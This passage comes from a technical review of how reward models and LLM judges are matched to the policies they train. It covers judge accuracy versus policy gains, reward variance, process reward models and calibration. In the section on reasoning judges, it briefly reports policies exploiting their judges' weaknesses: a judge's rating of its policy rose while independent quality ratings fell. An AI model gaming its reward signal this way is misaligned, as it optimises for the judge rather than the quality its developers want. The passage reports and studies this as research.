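| Qwen3-8B (stronger model) | 54.99 | 45.82 | 50.00 | 23.55 | 27.71 | 40.41 |
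| Qwen3-1.7B (the policy) | 57.91 | 44.17 | 54.16 | 33.30 | 27.50 | 43.41 |

The judge trained on the policy's own solutions produced the best policy. The two judges trained on other models' solutions produced slightly worse policies than the untrained judge, even though training had made both more accurate on held-out solutions from those models.

The difficulty of the training solutions doesn't easily explain this. Llama's solutions were the easiest to judge, Qwen3-8B's were the hardest, and the policy's own were in between, yet judges trained on Llama's or Qwen3-8B's solutions both led to worse policies. Using solutions from the policy's model family didn't help, since the judge trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions did no better than the one trained on Llama's.

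However, the lead depends heavily on HMMT24. Without that benchmark, the on-policy judge leads the prompted one by only 45.9 to 45.7, and the other two judges both average 44.6. On HMMT24, the on-policy judge's 33.3% and the prompted judge's 26.7% match 10 and 8 correct answers out of 30, so they probably come from a single attempt at each problem, although the researchers describe their results as averages over 16 attempts. If so, the on-policy judge leads the prompted one on HMMT24 by two problems.

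Without HMMT24, the on-policy judge's lead over the Llama-trained judge comes entirely from BRUMO25. On the other three benchmarks, the policies trained with these two judges have the same average, 43.19. Aggarwal and colleagues report results for one policy per judge, so repeating the training could change the order.

Two of their other results favour the on-policy judge more clearly. On a set of physics problems, the policy trained with it scored 18.75, compared with 16.48 for the prompted judge's policy. A policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B itself as the prompted judge averaged 41.29 on the five benchmarks, and 43.3 without HMMT24. So the judge trained on GPT-OSS-120B's labels gave better rewards than GPT-OSS-120B did.

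They also repeated the comparison between trained and prompted judges, this time giving both judges the reference answers. The trained judge's policy scored 43.24 and the prompted judge's scored 41.16. Without HMMT24, the scores were 46.6 and 45.6. Both this comparison and the physics test are evidence that training the judge helps, but neither included a judge trained on another model's solutions, so they can't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of matching.

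### A judge no stronger than the policy

The size of the judge mattered more than the source of its training data. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model was prompted to judge its own solutions, the policy's average rose from 35.20 to 38.84. Prompting a 32-billion-parameter model to judge them instead raised the average to 41.88. Training that larger judge on the policy's solutions added only 1.5 points more.

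Aggarwal and colleagues also trained the small judge on the policy's own solutions to the same kind of problem. Because the judge also came from the same checkpoint as the policy, the two were matched as closely as possible at the start of training. But learning from these solutions hardly improved the judge's accuracy. The policy trained with this judge averaged 37.79, about a point below the one trained with the untrained judge, and scored 15.11 in physics instead of 17.84.

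The researchers conclude that the judge has to be much more capable than the policy. A small model may be unable to recognize many of its own mistakes, in which case more examples of them won't help much. This limits how much matching can help a developer whose policy is already the strongest model available, unless the judge has another advantage, such as reference answers.

### The same test with scalar reward models

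A smaller experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) varied the source of the responses used to train scalar reward models. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, and every reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so none shared a lineage with the policy. For each prompt, the researchers sampled a pair of responses from either the policy or Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one.

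| Source of the response pairs | Policy's win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Again, the reward model trained on the policy's own responses produced a better policy than the one trained on another model's. Both responses in a Gemini pair are often good, so comparing them may teach a reward model little about the mistakes of an untuned base model.

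Using both sources gave the highest win rate but no gain on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against detailed criteria. *Chasing the Tail* suggests that Gemini's responses taught the reward model superficial features that appeal to language-model judges. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 both labeled the training data and judged the final comparisons. But the combined reward model also had more data, and a larger sample of GPT-4.1's preferences could alone have raised the win rate. Adding Gemini's responses to the policy's did no measurable damage, so the harm came from leaving out the policy's responses.

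### Different starting checkpoints

Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts how useful a reward model will be, and studied the starting checkpoint as part of that work. They began with best-of-N sampling. An 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring response to each prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good predictor of best-of-N performance.

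They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Here are the results by type of reward model:

| Starting checkpoint and training data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
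| Tulu, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with matching prompts | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

Among the nine well-matched reward models, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. Policy results levelled off for scores from 49.8 to nearly 69, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. The benchmark did identify the very bad reward models, whose labels the researchers had deliberately flipped.

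The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best samples, but they barely improved the policy. Some of these runs differ from the Tulu runs only in the starting checkpoint. With Tulu preference data and the same training settings, policies trained with two Tulu-based reward models scored 59.5 and 60.3, while one trained with a Llama-based reward model scored 56.4. With a larger data mixture, the policies scored 60.4 with Tulu and 54.5 and 55.8 with Llama. Starting the reward model from Llama instead of Tulu therefore lowered the policy's score by between 3 and 6 points.

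The reward model didn't have to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine reward models started from a later version of Tulu that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and they did about as well as the rest. But the Llama and Tulu models also share a base model, so the problem came from differences in their later training.

Malik and colleagues don't know what caused the problem. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, so a Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy toward Llama-like text. They repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. This part of the study used only three reward models and one policy. The reward models all had the same tokenizer as the policy, which excluded more distant model families.

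The results for prompts are harder to interpret. The two reward models in the second row of the table were trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in policy training. They also lacked the policy's own responses, which the Tulu preference data included. Their lower scores could come from unfamiliar prompts, missing on-policy responses, or both. Reward models trained on both datasets did as well as those trained on Tulu data alone. As in *Chasing the Tail*, adding other data did no harm as long as the matched data stayed in.

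Aggarwal and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a Qwen3 policy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the best public reward model on RewardBench 2. The policy's mathematics average rose only from 35.20 to 35.96. Training with Athene-RM-8B, another general reward model, instead lowered it to 29.75. These poor results can't be attributed to lineage alone, because the reward models matched neither the policy's family nor its responses, and they were scalar models used on mathematics, where careful checking helps.

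### Copying the recipe

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's preference data and training settings instead of using its finished checkpoint. Developers would apply these to a checkpoint from the policy's own lineage and include comparisons on the prompts that the policy will train on.

In an example from the researchers' own runs, a Llama-based reward model trained on the combined Tulu and Skywork data scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 and produced a policy that scored 54.5. They used the same data, learning rate and number of passes to train a reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT. That reward model scored only 67.9 on the benchmark, but its policy scored 60.4. The advice would be wrong for best-of-N sampling, because the Llama-based model picked better responses (56.4 compared with 53.8).

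Copying a recipe also takes fairly little compute. One pass of training for an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 64 GPU-hours, while a PPO run took 768 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for two days). If the preference data is public, the developer doesn't need to buy new labels unless the policy's prompts or responses differ too much from those in the data.

Developers who look only at benchmark accuracy would choose a different starting checkpoint. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved accuracy on the original RewardBench by 3% to 14%. They didn't train any policies. If Malik and colleagues' result holds more widely, a developer who switched model families for this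 accuracy gain could end up with a worse policy.

### More accurate judges and worse policies

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published a larger study of how a judge's accuracy relates to the policy it trains. Some of their creative-writing judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others gave only their choice. The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at all five sizes tested, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

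The researchers trained policies with both answer-only and reasoning judges in eight settings, matching the sizes of the judge and policy each time. The answer-only judge led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight. On average, its policies peaked 126 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. After their peaks, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points by the end of the run, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

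The policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge described earlier shows the pattern over time. Its gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, below the 542 of the policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge. Over the same steps, the trained judge's rating of its policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

The off-the-shelf judge's policy led at step 460, but ten steps earlier it was rated 414, behind the trained judge's policy at 577. The two policies were probably of similar quality by then, so the long decline from 803 is stronger evidence than the final ranking. Training the answer-only judge gave its policy a lead that lasted throughout the comparison, with a peak rating of 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf version.

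These judges learned only from human-written stories, so they were fitted to the task and not to the policy. During policy training, they compared pairs of stories by one language model, whose writing became increasingly repetitive. In this study, accuracy on human stories was a poor guide to which judge would train the better policy. The study had no judge trained on the policy's stories, so it leaves open whether one would have avoided the decline.

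The comparison between reasoning and answer-only judges also has weaknesses. The researchers trained the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges by supervised fine-tuning, so the training method, rather than the written reasoning, may explain the difference. The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model and may have favoured policies trained with similar judges. Another judge preferred the answer-only method's outputs by only a small margin.

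Here too, policies did better when trained with judges larger than themselves. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with answer-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the average gold rating of its five best checkpoints was 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630, respectively. (These ratings come from a different pool of comparisons, so they are not comparable with the 961 above.) With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked sooner, at about step 130, than a 4-billion-parameter policy, which peaked at about step 320. The larger policy may have been quicker to exploit the judge's weaknesses, though the researchers didn't test this.

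Dou and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness in POLAR, their general reward models. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one trained clearly better policies.

### The spread of a policy's scores

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which of two responses gets the higher score. Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order of the scores, since it keeps the top response however small its lead. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. This may be one reason benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results so much better than PPO results.

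Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse the spread with a quantity they call reward variance. For a prompt x and a policy π, it is

Var(x) = average over y drawn from π of (r(x, y) − m)², where m is the policy's average score on x

Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives very different scores to the responses that the policy tends to write.

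Razin and colleagues prove that low variance in a reward model's scores slows training, however accurate the model is. When all of a policy's likely responses to a prompt get similar scores, the gradient is small, so training changes the policy very little. They also show that the gradient can't grow quickly enough to make up for the slow start. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows in proportion to Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance averaged over the training prompts. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The bound holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score.

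Suppose two reward models score three kinds of proof:

| Proof | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| has a gap | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| wrong | −0.90 | 0.00 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B makes a mistake, because it scores the wrong proof above the one with a gap, so its accuracy is 67%. Now take a weak policy that writes wrong proofs and proofs with a gap equally often, and a strong policy that writes proofs with a gap and complete proofs equally often. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

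| Policy | Variance under A | Variance under B | Share of better proofs after training with A | Share of better proofs after training with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.49 | 0.0025 | nearly 100% | 12% |
| strong | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 60% | nearly 100% |

Both policies start out writing the better kind of proof half the time. Model A is the better choice for the weak policy, which model B makes worse. Model B is much more useful for the strong policy, even though it is less accurate. Model A correctly scores complete proofs higher, but by only 0.02 points, and the penalty cancels most of the incentive to change. Without a penalty, the strong policy would eventually learn to write complete proofs from either model, but it would take 50 times as long with model A.

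Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly, and that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another. The proofs assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each possible response. In their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on an imperfect reward model could work better than training on the true reward if the imperfect model gave a wider spread of scores.

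Variances can be compared only when scores are on a common scale. Multiplying every score by ten increases the variance a hundredfold without improving the reward model, so the researchers normalized the scores before comparing models. Some training algorithms also rescale scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, usually divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. In the proof example, this would make model A's gap of 0.02 as large as model B's gap of 1. With a real reward model, it would also magnify random errors. Razin and colleagues report that their findings also apply to GRPO.

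This is a reason to match a reward model to its policy, but a developer could do that without training the reward model on the policy's responses. They could sample responses from the policy, score them with several general reward models on a common scale, and rule out any model that gives nearly all of them the same score. This comparison needs no labels, but the developer would also have to check accuracy, because a reward model that scores at random can have high variance. They would have to repeat the comparison during training, since a reward model that separates a policy's early responses well may give similar scores to its later, better ones.

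### Errors that do no harm

The effect of a reward model's mistake also depends on how often the policy writes the response in question. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* starts from a simplified account of policy training, in which the upward or downward push on a response is

push on y = π(y) · (r(y) − m)

Here m is again the policy's average score. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the average and lowers the probability of those below it. The size of the change is also proportional to how likely the response already is.

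Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If the policy almost never produces a response, an error in its score has little effect on training. And if a bad response scores below the policy's average, training will discourage it whether its score is −0.5 or −0.9. Both kinds of error can still lower pairwise accuracy, for example when the reward model ranks two bad responses in the wrong order.

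Some mistakes can even speed up training. In one of the paper's simulations, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the rest have −1. If the policy writes the best response 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and the bad ones 79%, its average reward is −0.62. The push on each response is its probability times the gap between its reward and that average, which is 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, for the best response and 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284, for the mediocre one. Training on the true rewards thus favours the mediocre response more than 17 times as strongly. The policy soon writes little else, and then improves very slowly, because the best response is rare and only slightly better than the new average.

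Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average falls to −0.98, the push on the best response is about 0.020, and the push on the mediocre one is slightly negative, so the policy moves directly to the best response. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start.

The researchers saw a similar effect when they trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions in the same response, such as starting it with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, while a stricter one gave nothing unless the response followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work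 well.

The same error can hurt a policy that never writes the best response. The mediocre response is the only improvement that policy can learn, and a reward model that scores it too low keeps the policy from learning it. So accuracy measured without reference to the policy isn't enough to tell whether a given mistake will matter.

Raychev and colleagues similarly point out that two judges with the same error rate can change a policy in different ways if their mistakes fall on different pairs. During training, they also showed each pair to the judge in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The judge therefore influenced which pairs the policy learned from, as well as which response in each pair counted as better.

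*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It is the same as ordinary accuracy, except that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the responses that should have lost all score below the policy's average. A reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy. To calculate it, developers must estimate the policy's average score by sampling from it, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

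The researchers tested the measure by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, three times for each combination, and using another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Developers choosing between two reward models for reinforcement learning still have no good substitute for training a policy with each and having people, or an independent judge, compare the results.

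## Scores for single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so developers can use it before the policy has reached an answer. In beam search, for example, the policy proposes several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the policy continues only from the best. Many process reward models depend on a policy by definition, even without the distribution shift that affects whole-response scoring, because they estimate the chance that a model continuing from a given step will reach the right answer. A strong model and a weak one can have very different chances of correctly finishing the same partial solution, so the correct score depends on which one continues it.

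### Labels from sampled continuations

Human annotators can mark each step of a solution, but this is slow and expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, automated the work by defining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, a language model writes several continuations from that point, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key. If K of N continuations are right, the step can get either of two labels:

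soft label = K / N
hard label = 1 if K is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

If 3 of 8 continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The reward model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. Wang and colleagues labeled about 440,000 solutions with hard labels, using LLemma-7B to generate eight continuations per step.

The method takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. The resulting estimates are also rough. If a model succeeds half the time from a given step, the soft label has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. *SCAN* (2025) reports that reward models quickly overfit such noise.

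Hard labels also lose information when the continuing model is strong. If each of the model's eight continuations succeeds with probability p, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸, which is 57% when p is 10% and 99.6% when p is 50%. A strong model therefore gives almost the same hard labels to a step that leaves it a 50% chance of success and one that leaves it a 90% chance.

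### Two sources of error

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes both labels explicitly as functions of the policy that continues. In October 2026, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, used this dependence to split a reward model's error in two. Let π₁ be the policy that wrote the continuations for the labels, and π₂ the policy that the reward model will guide. For a partial solution c, let q₁(c) and q₂(c) be their chances of reaching the right answer. Then

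r(c) − q₂(c) = [r(c) − q₁(c)] + [q₁(c) − q₂(c)]

The first bracketed term is the reward model's prediction error for the labelling policy, which more labels or better training can reduce. The second is the difference between the two policies' success rates, which remains even if the reward model predicts the labelling policy perfectly.

Suppose a solution can continue with step A or step B, and two models have these chances of finishing correctly:

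| Next step | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 50% | 70% |

Step A might be a clever substitution that only the strong model can reliably carry through, and step B the start of a long but routine calculation. A perfect scorer for the weak model gives A 0.10 and B 0.50, with a first error of zero for both steps. If the strong model uses these scores, the second error is −0.80 for A and −0.20 for B, so the strong model chooses B and succeeds 70% of the time instead of 90%. The opposite mismatch does more damage here, because a perfect scorer for the strong model leads the weak model to choose A, where it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 50%.

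The policies will often agree on which step is better and differ only in how likely they are to succeed. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) note in *Know What You Don't Know* that such a difference doesn't affect beam search, which, like best-of-N sampling, uses only the order of the scores. Rescaling the weak model's scores therefore can't help the strong model in the example, because A would still score below B.

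### When the size of the score matters

Park and colleagues compared the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading open process reward model, with the actual success rates of six policies. They measured these rates by sampling continuations from each policy's own partial solutions to problems from MATH-500 and two years of the harder AIME competition. Calibration error here is the gap between the score and the success rate.

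| Policy | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Calibration error (points) | Accuracy on AIME | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 27.9 | 0.4% | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 23.7 | 2.7% | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 15.5 | 9.3% | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 9.8 | 8.9% | 35.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 47.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 11.0 | 14.1% | 50.8 |

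The scores were mostly too high. On MATH-500, the error was largest for the weakest policies, which is what we would expect from the second bracket if the scores reflect what a strong model can do. But on AIME, the most accurate policy had the largest error, so the mismatch between policies can't fully explain the error. The reward model may be worse at judging hard problems.

The researchers then retrained the reward model's final layer on continuations from the policies, using 500 other problems. The error fell to between 9 and 15 points on MATH-500 and below 10 on AIME. (The improvement for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, to 0.4 points, is less impressive than it looks. That model almost always fails, so a score near zero is almost always right.)

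Accurate probabilities are useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each has a chance p of being right, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct solution is

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p), rounded up

This is 2 samples when p is 90% and 44 when p is 10%. In the example, a scorer fitted to the strong model would recommend 2 samples after step A, which would give the weak model only a 19% chance of a correct solution.

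Park and colleagues observed this with Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500. With the original scores, their method drew about one sample per problem and reached 22.8% accuracy. Recalibrating the scores raised this to about 41 samples and 46.2% accuracy, close to the 47.6% from always drawing 64. They used the recalibrated scores only to set the number of samples, and chose among the samples using the original scores. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) presents another recalibration method, which worked well when the reward model already ranked solutions reliably.

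Qiao and colleagues also found inflated scores when a small model wrote the continuations, this time on mathematics problems with images. To correct them, they train several scoring layers on one language model, give more weight to the layers that best predict held-out labels, and then shift weight towards the lower scores. Average calibration error fell from 25.7 to 18.6 points, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Lowering the scores makes sense if the labelling policy is stronger than the one being guided. It would increase the error for the strong model in the example, whose chances the weak model's scores already underestimate.

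### Tests across generators

Labels from one model can help another, even a much larger one. In the original *Math-Shepherd* experiments, the labels came from LLemma-7B's continuations, and the resulting reward models were used to choose among 256 solutions from models with 34 to 70 billion parameters. This beat a majority vote by 1.6 to 5.1 points on MATH-500. But all these generators had been fine-tuned on the same mathematics dataset, so their solutions may have been fairly alike.

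Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, tested a bigger change of policy. Their label for a step is

(1/η) · log(1 + p · (exp(η) − 1))

where p is the labelling policy's success rate. When η is close to zero, this is the soft label, and when η is very large it approaches the hard one. The label always rises with p, so it changes the spacing between steps but not their order. A perfect scorer for the weak model would still choose B.

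They trained a reward model on 1.5 million step labels from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, then used it to choose solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose more slowly with the number of samples than it had for the Mistral policy. They suggest that the reward model gave low scores to steps the Mistral model couldn't finish but the stronger model could, as in the example. A stronger policy also has fewer mistakes to correct, which could also explain the slower rise.

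A second reward model, trained on labels from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, chose among solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which gets 66.2% of MATH-500 right on its own. Accuracy rose to 70.4% with 8 samples and was still 70.4% with 64. The mismatch between reward model and policy may not explain this plateau, because gains on MATH-500 also tailed off when the same reward model scored solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Measuring the effect of the mismatch would require a comparison with a reward model trained on OpenMath2's own continuations.

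Yuan and colleagues avoided sampling continuations. They trained an implicit reward model on whole solutions marked right or wrong, then scored each step by adding up the implicit reward over its tokens. They prove that the running total up to a step is a kind of average of the final reward over the ways the starting model might continue, so the score still depends on a policy even though it requires no sampling from it. With one training loss, preparing the data and training the reward model took about a thirty-ninth of the computation needed for their own version of *Math-Shepherd*. With another loss, DPO, it took even less.

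They tested the DPO version on three generators, although its training solutions came only from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested two public reward models from a group called RLHFlow. Both had started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but one learned from a fine-tuned Mistral model's data and the other from DeepSeek-Math's. These are the best-of-64 results on MATH-500:

| Reward model | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
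|---|---|---|---|
| none (one sample) | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| *Math-Shepherd* method, same solutions | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% |
| implicit, trained with DPO | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 30.2% | 50.6% | 71.2% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 25.2% | 55.8% | 73.0% |

The implicit reward model helped both a much weaker generator and a much stronger one. The RLHFlow results are closer to the reversal in the example. The reward model trained on Mistral data was 5.0 points better for the Mistral generator, while the one trained on DeepSeek data was 5.2 points better for Llama-3.1-8B. The order was less stable for the 70-billion-parameter generator, where the Mistral-data model was slightly ahead with 4 or 16 samples. Leads of this size are suggestive at best on a test of 500 problems.

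In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared more reward models on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that process reward models generalize poorly across policies. Beam search gave poor results with the *Math-Shepherd* and RLHFlow models, sometimes worse than a majority vote. With reward models from Skywork and Qwen, it improved steadily with more samples. But largely the same reward models did well on both policies and the same ones did badly, which looks at least as much like a difference in the reward models' quality as a mismatch with the policy. The researchers also report good results from a 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 72-billion-parameter policy.

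The comparison of search methods shows more about how errors spread. The weaker reward models usually did better in best-of-N sampling, which scores only finished solutions, than in beam search, where one bad score can discard the right path early. Traits of the labelling policy, such as solution length, may also carry over to searches guided by the reward model. Solutions averaged 333 tokens in the DeepSeek data and 237 in the Mistral data, and searches guided by the DeepSeek-data model used nearly twice as many tokens as those guided by the Mistral-data model.

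It can even help to continue from a step with a different policy. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores a step partly by how much it changes the success rate of a separate policy, called the prover. A good prover separates the original policy's steps more clearly than that policy does, without being too different from it. The paper suggests starting with the original policy plus best-of-K sampling as the prover. Suppose a weak policy has a 1% chance of reaching a correct answer after one step and a 5% chance after another. If a checker could always pick out a correct answer, best-of-16 sampling would raise these chances to 15% and 56%. The steps keep the same order, but the difference between them is about ten times as large and much easier to detect in a few continuations.

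### Labels for whether a step is correct

Annotators can instead mark whether a step follows from the ones before it. This label doesn't depend on which model continues the solution. It can disagree with a label based on whether the model reaches the correct answer, because a model may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a right one.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three ways of labelling reasoning steps, using Alibaba's Qwen models. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with sampled continuations and with a 72-billion-parameter judge, and also used a smaller set of human labels. They tested the resulting reward models on choosing the best of eight solutions and on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The ProcessBench score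 combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Continuation labels did best at choosing solutions and worst at finding errors. Their definition would suggest an advantage in choosing solutions, because best-of-8 checks only the final answer, and the continuations came from the same model series as the policy being tested. But the differences in choosing solutions are small, and a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, better than all three kinds of labels. The gap in finding errors is much larger. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, human labels scored 44.3 and continuation labels scored 19.8.

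Correctness labels are therefore better for locating mistakes, or for checking an argument when the reasoning matters as well as the answer. Developers can also keep them when the policy changes, although a reward model trained on them may still misjudge unfamiliar writing. They are less useful for guiding the policy, because steps A and B in the example could both be logically valid, and the labels would then give no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them, or deciding how many more samples to draw, requires estimating what this particular policy can finish.

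Developers can combine the judge's labels with those from continuations. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a reward model trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The Qwen reward model that Park and colleagues tested was trained on data filtered this way. Its training therefore partly rewarded correctness, which may explain some of its apparent overconfidence, since a valid step can still leave a weak model with little chance of success.

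*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to mark each step of a solution and then the whole solution, but rewards it only for the final verdict. This method requires no annotators or continuations. Because the step labels get no direct supervision, they need to be checked separately. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, rewarding only a judge's final choice made its intermediate comparisons less accurate.

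### PRISM and false approval

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a training method called PRISM. PRISM starts from human correctness labels and trains the reward model to avoid the errors that most damage a policy. The paper calls the method policy-aware, although it doesn't fit the reward model to one policy's success rates.

Wrongly approving a bad response does more lasting harm in best-of-N sampling than wrongly rejecting a good one. Suppose a policy is right with probability p, and a checker approves every correct response and a share α of the wrong ones. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches

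p / (p + (1 − p) · α)

If the checker approves half the wrong responses, a policy that is right 30% of the time can reach at most 46% accuracy, while one that is right 70% of the time can reach 82%. Wrong rejections only increase the number of samples needed. So a checker with the same error rates for every policy still helps some policies more than others.

PRISM trains on pairs of next steps for the same partial solution, one right and one wrong. To get more pairs, it takes a later step from the solution and labels that step wrong because it comes too soon. On a benchmark of step errors, this reduced wrong approvals from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised wrong rejections from 4.3% to 12.7%. The later step may be mathematically valid, so the method could penalize a strong policy that skips routine steps.

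Agrawal and colleagues tested PRISM on Qwen generators, which are from the same model family as the reward model, and on Llama-3.2-3B. PRISM beat the original Qwen reward model on both. The best-of-N gains were especially large for Llama, but that test used only 100 problems. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each reward model. PRISM raised the policy's accuracy from 31.2% to 42.5% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but only from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500, and accuracy on olympiad problems fell from 5.0% to 4.0%.

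## Keeping a reward model current

Developers can start with a general reward model and adapt it to a particular policy, updating it as the policy changes. In the policy-training experiments, reward models trained on mixed data worked well as long as some of the data came from the policy, and at Meta each new batch of labels brought accuracy back up. Labels are expensive, but several recent methods update a reward model without buying any. The problems such an update can fix depend on where its information about human preferences comes from.

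### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole training process four times in a simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for annotators. Each round had five steps:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picks the better response in each pair.
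3. The researchers train a new reward model on these pairs, with or without pairs from earlier rounds. It always starts from the same small language model.
4. They train a policy against the reward model with 6,000 steps of PPO.
5. That policy writes the responses for the next round.

The experiments compared different ways of combining the data, combining the reward models and choosing the policy's starting point in step 4. Nearly every setting had eight random seeds, which is a lot for this kind of experiment.

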